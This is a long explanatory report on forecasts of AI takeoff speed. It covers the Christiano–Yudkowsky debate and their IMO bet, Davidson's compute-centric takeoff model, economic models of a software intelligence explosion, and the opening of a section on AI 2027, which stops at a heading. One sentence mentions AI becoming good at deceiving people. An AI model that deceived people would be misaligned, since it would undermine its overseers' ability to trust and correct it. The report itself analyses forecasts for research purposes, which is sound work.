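Christiano relied more on trends. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which he and Yudkowsky debated, he argued that a slower takeoff means faster progress in the years before it. AI would be transforming the economy before it became far more capable than people. His test was whether world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. In later comments he gave about a 30% chance that the one-year doubling would come first, and a 10–20% chance to the more extreme future Yudkowsky imagined. Even in Christiano's gradual takeoff, the world economy would grow much faster than it ever has.

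The essay also explained the chimpanzee precedent differently. Natural selection had not favoured apes for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could improve that ability enormously. AI developers, however, aim at useful abilities from the beginning, so they should find the easy improvements early.

Christiano expected human researchers alone to double AI's efficiency about once a year. Once AI did most of the research, a doubling might take six months, and later doublings would come faster. This is growth with p above 1, so he and Yudkowsky agreed that progress would accelerate. Christiano thought the long-run acceleration of economic growth supported this form of growth, though he acknowledged debate about whether the historical data fit it specifically.

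One reader complained that Christiano kept asking for continuous change and Yudkowsky for distinct events, as if the two were incompatible. The reader proposed a simple equation:

da/dt = h + ra

Here a is the quality of AI, h is the rate at which people improve it, and r measures how strongly AI contributes to its own improvement. At first people make nearly all the improvements, so quality rises linearly. Once ra is much larger than h, growth is exponential.

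Made-up numbers show what the equation can and can't explain. Suppose people add one unit of quality a year, starting from zero. If r is 0.5, AI's share of the progress rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.4 years. If r is 5, the same rise takes a little over five months. The curve is smooth in both cases, so continuity alone doesn't guarantee much warning. But with r at 5, AI starts contributing more than people when its quality is only 0.2, a level people could have reached alone in about ten weeks.

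Christiano made the same point in words. He argued that when AI takes over from human researchers, it should improve itself on about the same timescale as they had been improving it, because an AI that could do this much faster would have taken over earlier. Decades of slow human progress followed by a sudden rise would require a jump in r itself.

Yudkowsky's thresholds would supply that jump. A reader compared his view to a steam locomotive that moves only as fast as people can push it until its pistons are installed, and then soon reaches full speed. Another reader pointed out that real steam engines began as inefficient pumps and took many decades of improvement before they could move themselves. Christiano made a similar argument about Go in a discussion with Yudkowsky and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. The three disagreed about how large a jump DeepMind's AlphaGo had been, and Christiano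 asked whether neural networks had caused a noticeable jump in the long-term graph of chess programs' strength.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, joined a later conversation with Christiano and colleagues and questioned the use of such patterns. He argued that the small effect of most past innovations doesn't change whether an algorithm exists that can do science as well as people without vast computing power. Bensinger is right that the pattern cannot rule out an exception, but it can still be a reason to think an exception unlikely, which is how Christiano used it.

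### What Christiano wanted from a mechanism

After the dialogues, Nate Soares, who had moderated some of them and worked with Yudkowsky, defended the old emphasis on recursive self-improvement. He said its important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would quickly leave humans far behind. Christiano did not dispute that AI would eventually improve itself, but he wanted to know why an AI would be so much better at AI research than at other work that self-improvement would begin a special stage.

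Yudkowsky had once suggested that an AI with the right equipment might be a vastly better programmer than humans, who have brain regions that specialise in vision but none that specialise in computer code. Christiano replied that actual AI programmers learn much as people do and use similar tools. He thought their ability would probably reach human level at around the same time as AI's other abilities. In that case AI would speed up research a little before it sped it up a lot, and we could forecast takeoff by measuring the progress made by human researchers.

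Soares said his view did not depend much on self-improvement. He expected an AI to cross some threshold like the one that separates humans from chimpanzees, and he thought he or Yudkowsky had probably confused such thresholds with the point at which self-improvement takes off. The reason he gave for expecting thresholds was that an AI able to do one science would probably have the machinery to do the others. Christiano asked whether anything in machine learning already behaved this way, or whether the expectation came entirely from the comparison with chimpanzees.

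Christiano wanted a mechanism that would make r jump, and preferably an example of something similar in existing AI. Soares's answer was about how widely an AI's abilities would spread. To explain a jump in r, he would also need to show that an AI acquires those abilities suddenly.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement they could test against events, but this was difficult because they mostly disagreed about what would happen shortly before AI transformed the world. Christiano gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, but Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet on this before the world changed beyond recognition. They ended up comparing forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which top school students from around the world attempt six very hard problems.

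*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records both forecasts from November 2021. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the IMO would reach gold-medal standard in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano had started below 4% for gold. He explained that he raised the figure after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds, and his explanation is preserved on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the forecasts.

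AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who announced that an experimental language model had done it under the same rules as human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Google announced a gold-standard result within days. Both models solved five of the six problems and missed the last, which was the hardest. The market resolved in favour of gold after Christiano confirmed the result.

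Yudkowsky gained one bit of evidence when an AI won gold, because he had given that outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had trusted both men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit. One commenter thought that doubling was far too strong an update from a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

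He had also said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the slow, smooth growth of AI models does. But he called the forecast mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Companies had invested little in automated theorem proving, so a surprise there would not refute his claim that progress is smooth where many people compete. There was also almost no trend to extrapolate.

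The way gold arrived further weakens the case for abruptness. DeepMind had reached silver standard a year earlier, in 2024. Wei's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), also compared successive mathematics tests by how long top humans need for a problem, and the times rose from about 0.1 minutes to 1, 10 and then 100. That looks like rapid but fairly regular progress. Yudkowsky also hadn't treated mathematics as a test of the deeper intelligence he expected to cause a takeoff. In the dialogues, Ngo predicted that AI would master mathematics by relatively shallow methods, as it had mastered Go, and Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science. Both forecasters had thought gold unlikely, so the result is good evidence that AI was advancing faster than either expected, but weaker evidence about whether takeoff will be sudden.

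## Davidson's 2023 simulation of compute, automation and the economy

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff mainly from precedents and trends. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson tried to calculate how long takeoff would last. The research group Epoch turned his equations into a program, the Full Takeoff Model, which anyone can run online with their own numbers. The model's median forecast was a takeoff of about three years.

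### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any work that a person does with the brain or could do remotely, so it includes diagnosing a plumbing leak but not turning the wrench. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could automate the task profitably, and within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task.

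The choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving vehicles might reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Roughly half of the world's annual output of about $100 trillion goes to workers, so at 20% AI could add about $10 trillion a year.

This definition covers what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. The first part of the full study, *Takeoff speeds report*, explains that regulation or a shortage of equipment could hold back AI's economic impact for decades. Christiano's test, which compares how long world output takes to double, measures impact. Davidson thought impact was probably more important but harder to forecast. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that AI would take about three years to become able to do the remaining tasks, but that people would take about ten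 to use it for nearly all of them.

### Effective compute and the gap

The model measures AI's ability by the "effective compute" in the largest training run. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that chips perform during training. Effective compute also takes account of better algorithms. If a new algorithm needs only a tenth of the operations that a 2020 algorithm needed for the same result, each operation counts as ten. This gives

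effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson guessed that 10^36 FLOP would be enough to train AI for every cognitive task with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. He started from Bio Anchors, an earlier study by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that compared AI training with the computing done by brains. He guessed that training AI for 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10^32 FLOP, which leaves a gap of four factors of ten, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

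The Open Philanthropy report acknowledges that there was little evidence for the size of this gap. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute for its language model GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five factors of ten. Data on human brains suggest a much smaller gap. A brain 10% larger is associated with about five extra IQ points, and if this relationship held over a much wider range, one or two factors of ten would be enough. But the gap could also exceed five factors of ten if AI can learn the easiest fifth of tasks from examples lasting seconds but needs examples lasting months for the rest.

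A simplified calculation from the report shows how the length of takeoff depends on the gap. Suppose AI doesn't help with research at all. Developers can gain a one-time factor of ten by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. Better chips, better software and more spending add about 0.4 factors of ten a year. If the gap is G factors of ten, takeoff lasts roughly (G − 1) / 0.4 years.

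| Compute gap | Factors of ten | Takeoff without help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2 | 2.5 years |
| 10,000 times | 4 | 7.5 years |
| 1 million times | 6 | 12.5 years |

Widening the gap from two factors of ten to four triples the length of takeoff, because the one-off gain covers one factor of ten in either case, leaving three to cross instead of one.

### Investment and automation

The full model replaces the fixed yearly rate with a cycle of calculations:

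1. Multiply software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to find the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. Use the result to find the share of tasks that AI can do.
3. Calculate how much research people, AI and equipment do together.
4. Update software, chips, economic output and spending, then start again.

Investment follows its recent trend until AI can do enough for investors to "wake up" to its value. The Open Philanthropy report puts this threshold at 6% of tasks in its main text and at 3% in a footnote. After that, the largest training run's share of the world's chips triples every year until it reaches a limit, and world spending on AI computing doubles about every three years. The workforce and equipment in chip research grow by 17% a year instead of about 4%, and the workforce in software research grows by 25% instead of about 20%.

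Davidson used past data to estimate how much progress this research would bring. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research had led to roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. For software, the figure was about 1.25, close to the 1.2 that Forethought later cited.

AI speeds up research by taking over tasks. If it does half of them, people can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much of it done. As long as AI keeps up with its own half, total output doubles. Adding more AI raises output further, but the work that only people can do increasingly holds everything up. In general, if AI does a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between

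1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)³

Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and 64. The upper figures, which are the lower ones cubed, assume unlimited AI labour. The exponent comes from Davidson's estimate of how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. The same reasoning applies to the whole economy, where growth pays for larger training runs. Physical equipment also limits output, as does the computing power available for experiments in software research.

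### What the model predicted

Davidson added these parts one at a time, which showed how each changed the forecast. The simplified calculation gave about eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully and adding extra bottlenecks raised this to about twelve. Letting AI contribute to research and economic growth reduced it to about five.

He then ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs, which brought the median down to about three years. One reason is that the gap cannot be wide if full automation is easy to reach. Another is that AI research may be easier to automate than other work, so AI could already be speeding up its own development by the 20% mark. He also tried a much lower estimate of the compute needed for full automation. The takeoff lengths in the table apply only to runs that reach full automation by 2100.

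| Median compute needed for full automation | 10th percentile of takeoff length | Median | 90th percentile | Median year of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10^36 FLOP | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years | 2043 |
| About 10^31 FLOP | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 6.1 years | 2034 |

The compute needed for full automation affected takeoff speed more than any other input, and the gap came second. The loss of efficiency when more researchers work at the same time came third, and the returns to software research came fourth. If full automation needs less compute, the gap can't be as wide, and developers probably still have plenty of chips to move into the largest training run.

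The model contains no sudden jumps in AI's ability, yet takeoff took less than a year in more than a tenth of the runs. Christiano expected smooth progress to produce a more gradual takeoff than that.

Davidson's own forecast had the same median of three years but a wider range, from 0.3 years at the 10th percentile to 20 years at the 90th. The model leaves out practical delays in developing and using AI, which would make takeoff longer. It also leaves out sudden jumps, though Davidson put the chance of a substantial jump around human level at about 6%.

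Despite its detail, the model ranks every ability on one scale, so more effective compute unlocks tasks in a fixed order, whatever the tasks are. It leaves out the supply of training data and assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move to other work immediately. The model can forecast when AI could add trillions of dollars to the economy, but it cannot represent when AI becomes good at deceiving people.

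### Reviews and criticism

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for comments. One of them, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer thought a new technique might lead to full automation within the decade, which would make the report's forecast much too slow. But if progress did follow a model like Davidson's, the reviewer expected a wider gap and possibly a slower takeoff than Davidson predicted.

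The second doubt was about the evidence for the gap. AI is already superhuman at some tasks and hopeless at others, so improvement within one skill is weak evidence of how far apart the easiest and hardest jobs are. The reviewer thought several of Davidson's estimates were minimum values, and that he should have relied on the largest instead of averaging them. In the companion post, Davidson acknowledged that most of the evidence for a small gap, including the brain comparisons, ignores AI's uneven abilities. He kept a wide range for this input, but based his central estimate partly on those comparisons.

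The reviewer also questioned whether a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by a fixed amount. In one experiment, the advantage of transformers over an older kind of neural network grew with the size of the training run. A fixed multiplier based on the training runs of the time would understate that advantage by a factor of about 150 at 10^36 FLOP. The published report kept the fixed multiplier and listed it among the framework's assumptions.

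Davidson had partly accounted for the time organisations need to adopt AI by assuming a smaller gap. The reviewer replied that a smaller gap cannot always represent a delay, because a fixed delay rules out infinite growth, as Ord also found. Davidson expected only short delays within AI research, where there are no customers to persuade and fewer regulations, but he still lengthened his own forecasts by about 30% to allow for delays and other practical work. The reviewer also suggested testing the model by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the following decade. Davidson does not mention such a test in his list of limitations.

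Davidson did act on one of the reviewer's requests, which was to allow for AI that makes up for a smaller training run by thinking longer about each problem. The published report includes this option and estimates that it brings full automation about five years closer. The addition was valuable because longer thinking later proved successful.

Another critic examined the program's code and found that raising the compute needed for full automation, while holding the requirement for 20% of tasks fixed, lowers the compute needed for the earliest tasks. If new evidence raised the estimate for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and left the 20% requirement at 10^32, the program would lower the requirement for the first 5% of tasks from about 4 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^29, and investment would start to ramp up about two and a half years earlier. Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together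 above the 20% mark, they are probably bunched together below it too. That is a reasonable guess, but the program treats it as certain, and few users would notice the assumption.

The same critic objected to one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives sooner. Davidson reasoned that a wider gap between the 20% mark and full automation puts the 20% mark earlier, so AI starts helping with research earlier. The critic replied that whatever slows takeoff in reality, such as difficulty fitting AI into existing jobs, might also make early AI less helpful. The conclusion follows when a user changes only the gap, but real causes may change several inputs at once.

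Davidson also encouraged a reader to publish a review arguing that his dates were too early. The reader worried that AI-written text would spoil the web as a source of training data, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would delay the supply of advanced chips by about 20 months. Davidson had already listed data as a missing input, though he thought it could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly the supply of data grew.

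### The forecast in late 2026

Investment has grown earlier and faster than Davidson expected. In the model's central run, investors woke up in about 2034, and Davidson assumed that spending would then double every three years. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. At that rate, spending doubles in about 15 months, though not all of it buys computing for AI.

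Investors funded AI before it covered its costs, apparently because of what they expect it to earn. Davidson's model instead ties their response to the share of tasks AI can already do. Davidson estimates that AI able to do 6% of cognitive tasks could add about $3 trillion a year to world output. In August and September 2026, Reuters and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put annualised revenue at more than $65 billion for Anthropic and nearly $70 billion for OpenAI. Revenue understates what AI is worth to its users and does not measure how many tasks AI could do if organisations adapted to it.

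Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This doesn't show that AI research has passed Davidson's 20% mark, because people still supervise the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. His mark also requires AI that could replace the people who do those tasks.

The three-year estimate remains untested, but the early rise in investment could shorten or lengthen takeoff. If total spending keeps growing this fast, developers will cross the gap sooner. But they may also use up the one-off gain from concentrating chips in a single training run before AI reaches the 20% mark. In the simplified calculation, losing that gain would lengthen takeoff from 7.5 to 10 years for a gap of four orders of magnitude.

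## The software feedback loop reduced to one number

Davidson's simulation tracked chips, spending, research and the whole economy. In 2025 he and his colleagues asked a narrower question. If AI could do all the research that goes into AI software, and nobody added computing power, would progress keep speeding up, or would it slow down as the easy improvements ran out? They call the first outcome a "software intelligence explosion". In the simplest model, the outcome depends on whether one number, the returns to research, is above or below 1.

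### Deriving the threshold

The model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant through the twentieth century although the number of researchers grew exponentially. Ord sets out its main equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

A′ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, A′ is the rate at which it improves, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The two exponents have the following meanings:

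- **λ (lambda)** allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating.
- **β (beta)** measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed group of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

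If β is above 0 and the number of researchers is fixed, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. In Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially because the population was also growing exponentially.

AI changes this, because better software can increase the number of researchers. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the computing power that runs it. The amount of AI labour is then

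L = C × A

so if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

A′ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is the growth equation from the start of the report, with k = δ × C^λ and

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. The ratio r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. This is exact if λ is 1, and otherwise holds as long as research effort grows at a steady rate.

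Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, while most of the economic work on the software loop uses it for λ/β. Both quantities cross the threshold at 1, but they differ everywhere else. With λ at 1, a λ/β of 3 corresponds to a p of only 1.67, so using 3 as the exponent in the growth equation would greatly overstate how explosive the growth is.

The value of r also doesn't determine the speed of growth by itself. An r of 2 could come from λ = 1 and β = 0.5, or from λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2. In the first case, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and in the second, 87% as long.

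### A fizzle and an explosion

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software is efficient enough for the same computers to run two such AIs. The next doubling takes more papers because the easiest discoveries have already been made, but two AIs are now writing papers. The table compares a case where each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last with a case where it needs 1.5 times as many. The values of r and p assume no duplicated effort.

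| | Fizzle | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Papers needed for the first three doublings | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Months needed for the first three doublings | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |
| r | 0.63 | 1.71 |
| p | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| Time to complete ten doublings | 19 years | 7.5 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both worlds, so each doubling needs more papers than the one before. Each doubling also doubles the number of AIs, so the doublings speed up if each needs less than twice as many papers as the last, and slow down if each needs more. In the explosion, where they speed up, the number of AIs in the model reaches infinity after eight months.

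Progress can still be rapid for a while when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. They think leading AI systems now improve roughly this much in a year from all sources, including extra chips, but in this case the improvement would come when AI could already do all the research. If r were 3, the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

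The one-month starting point is a guess. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months. The computers that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years they could probably run millions. That much extra labour might cut the doubling time to a month or two. But the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

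### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over software research, because people also improve software. They compare how many times efficiency has doubled with how many times cumulative research effort has doubled over the same period. Eth and Davidson collected estimates, most of them by Epoch, from several fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
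| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider Epoch's estimate for image recognition the most relevant. From 2012 to 2022, the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, and its range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for algorithms in general is much cruder. It divides the typical algorithm's 28% annual efficiency gain by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4.

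These estimates don't measure exactly what the model requires. The image recognition estimate, for example, is about the compute needed to train a system, whereas the model depends on how many AIs a given set of chips can run. Eth and Davidson also adjust for two effects that the estimates leave out. Better prompting, tools and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training methods, and this might double r. Software research also gives AI new abilities, which might double r again. They arrive at a range of about 1 to 4.

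They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year and the AI researchers in the model would not. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed, but give no percentage. The adjustments are about as large as the distance between most of the estimates and 1, and they rest mainly on judgement, so the data alone would not support a much firmer conclusion.

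Forethought cites the central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Drawing on this estimate and Epoch's data, Forethought puts the probability that the software loop would accelerate by itself at about 50%.

Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability. People were the first animals intelligent enough to do science, and are unlikely to be the most intelligent that could exist. Forethought guesses that software could become about a trillion times more efficient. It assumes that the first AI to match the best humans will need 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in learning, and that software could become ten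 million times more efficient than the brain. The ten million figure is very uncertain.

### The dispute over precision

Davidson and Houlden wanted to estimate not only whether an explosion would happen but how large it would be. Their model has three main inputs: the speed-up when AI first takes over the research, the value of r, and the distance to the limits of software. They gave each input a range and ran the model many times with values picked at random from those ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation).

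A critic complained in the comments that the paper contained far more statistics and formality than its sparse evidence could justify. Many people want to know how takeoff will go, and some may base important decisions on the answer. Few will spend hours reading the paper, as the critic had, so most will probably overestimate the evidence for its forecast. The critic's main example was the limits that determine the explosion's size. Davidson had advertised an estimate of "exactly how big" the explosion might be, but the critic could find no evidence about those limits in the paper.

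Davidson answered that the model was simple and that he had examined each of its few inputs from several angles to make the estimates more robust. Writing down the mathematics let others see his reasoning and try their own numbers. The summary described the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", and an earlier draft had even more warnings, which reviewers thought excessive. He believed the paper offered at least as much evidence as earlier work such as Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He also pointed out that people publish best guesses about when advanced AI will arrive, although the evidence there is weak too.

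To estimate the limits on efficiency, Davidson had asked various people how far it could improve beyond the level of the brain, then had others review the answers. He conceded that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in his simulation, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. He removed the word "exactly" and added warnings about guesswork.

But he thought the paper did contain some evidence about the size of the explosion. If r is already below 1, the explosion will be short. If r starts above 1, it could easily fall below 1 during a ten-billionfold improvement. An improvement that large would be about ten years of progress at recent rates, and more than many technologies have achieved in their entire history.

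Another reader compared the paper to calculating the area of a square to ten digits when its sides are known only to within 10%. Davidson agreed with the principle but said that he had rounded his results and that his inputs did not interact in complicated ways. The reader still thought the effort was futile, because the distance to the limits alone could make the difference between slightly better programming tools and an almost godlike AI.

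Davidson asked the critic whether the forecast would be better with less detail. Davidson has the stronger case on this question, because anyone who discards the simulation still has to guess the same three inputs and combine them in their head. But the critic is right that the detail misleads readers, because a simulation produces precise-looking percentages however weak its inputs are. In this case, Davidson agreed that one of the ranges was much too narrow.

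### Why computing power might hold research back

In the derivation above, computing power matters only because it runs AI researchers. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If a company suddenly has a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more computing power for experiments, its research may speed up by much less than a factor of a hundred.

Economists would ask whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. A taxi company's drivers and cars are complements, because a company with ten cars gains almost nothing by hiring a thousand drivers. Mechanical diggers and workers with shovels are substitutes, because enough workers with shovels can dig the same trench as a digger.

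Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, bring this into Jones's equation. They replace the number of researchers with a measure of research effort, F, which combines labour L with computing power for experiments, K:

F = [γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

The number γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas form.

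The numbers below are made up to show how much σ matters. They give the two inputs equal weight and hold computing power fixed.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 times | 2,550 times |

With σ at 0.5, research effort can never more than double, however many AIs join in. The condition for an explosion therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, r × (1 − γ) must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

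### Opposite answers from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should have responded by using much more computing power per employee if computing power and researchers are good substitutes, but the ratio should have changed little if they are strong complements.

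The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25.

The baseline version measures computing power directly and puts σ at 2.58, so labour and computing power are strong substitutes. The other version measures the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and puts σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

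The results differ because calculations became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, but leading models grew so quickly that experiments of their size became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing, which looks like replacing labour with a cheaper input if calculations are what count, but like paying more for something indispensable if large experiments are.

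So the main question is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Eth and Davidson think they often can. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them, and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. More efficient software would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

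In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, if better software reduces the computing power needed for small experiments and the largest training runs by the same factor, and companies use the savings to train more capable models, the number of experiments they can run at the new frontier doesn't change. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the size allows a thousand times as many, but this is a one-off gain unless AI keeps getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. The frontier version may be too pessimistic about a software explosion, however, since AI could concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as prompting.

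The data cannot establish which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This assumption is especially damaging for the frontier version because it keeps the number of possible frontier experiments constant throughout the data. The baseline version has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, yet σ changed enormously.

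The baseline estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, σ fell to 1.49. When they calculated computing prices differently, it fell to 0.89. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although its margin of error includes 1. If σ were 0.89, a software explosion would eventually hit the same ceiling as in the frontier version, but much later.

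### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue in an essay for Epoch that the available data are not enough to determine whether a software explosion would happen. They made new estimates of r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. The central estimates were all above 1 but very uncertain.

Ho and Whitfill then tried a different measure for language models, based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. They give computing about two-thirds of the weight in research effort because it accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. These figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

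Both measures miss research done elsewhere. For example, language models use a technique inspired by work on image recognition, which a count of papers about language would leave out. OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. Progress is poorly measured too. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume that progress was steady, although the arrival of models that reason at length may have sped it up. Some earlier estimates of λ were even above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress.

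They also doubt that Jones's equation applies this far from the conditions it describes. He designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion could multiply research labour a thousandfold or more within a few years. The equation implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes, but experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ord examines this problem in his 2026 work on delays. The model also counts the number of AIs, but nobody knows how many extra researchers an AI that is twice as intelligent would be worth.

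The simplest way to account for fixed computing power is to assume that it combines with labour in the Cobb–Douglas form, with labour given a third of the weight. Once computing power stops growing, only labour's share counts, so Ho and Whitfill divide each of their estimates of r by three, which brings them all below 1. The same correction would turn Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 into about 0.3 to 1.3, lower than the 0.5 to 2 they chose by judgement.

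Better statistics on the same companies would not remove these problems, so Ho and Whitfill propose experiments:

- **Computing budgets.** Give researchers different amounts of computing power at random and compare how much each group improves the software. This would test directly whether labour can make up for scarce computing power.
- **Scaling.** Develop algorithms in small training runs and check whether they still work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of computing power would hold research back less.
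- **Data.** Train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, to find out how much of the progress comes from better data. If most of it does, an explosion might be less likely, though AI could also learn to produce better data.

Whitfill and Wu likewise plan randomised trials to estimate σ. Neither their paper nor the Epoch essay reports results from such an experiment. The most informative scaling tests would need as much computing power as the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford.

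## AI 2027: a month-by-month scenario and the model behind it

The models of the software loop leave out governments, spies and company politics. In April 2025 a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story that includes them. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, whose AI becomes far more capable than any human by the end of 2027. The group published several numerical forecasts with the story, including one of when AI will take over coding and one of how fast takeoff will be after that.

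### The story and the forecasts

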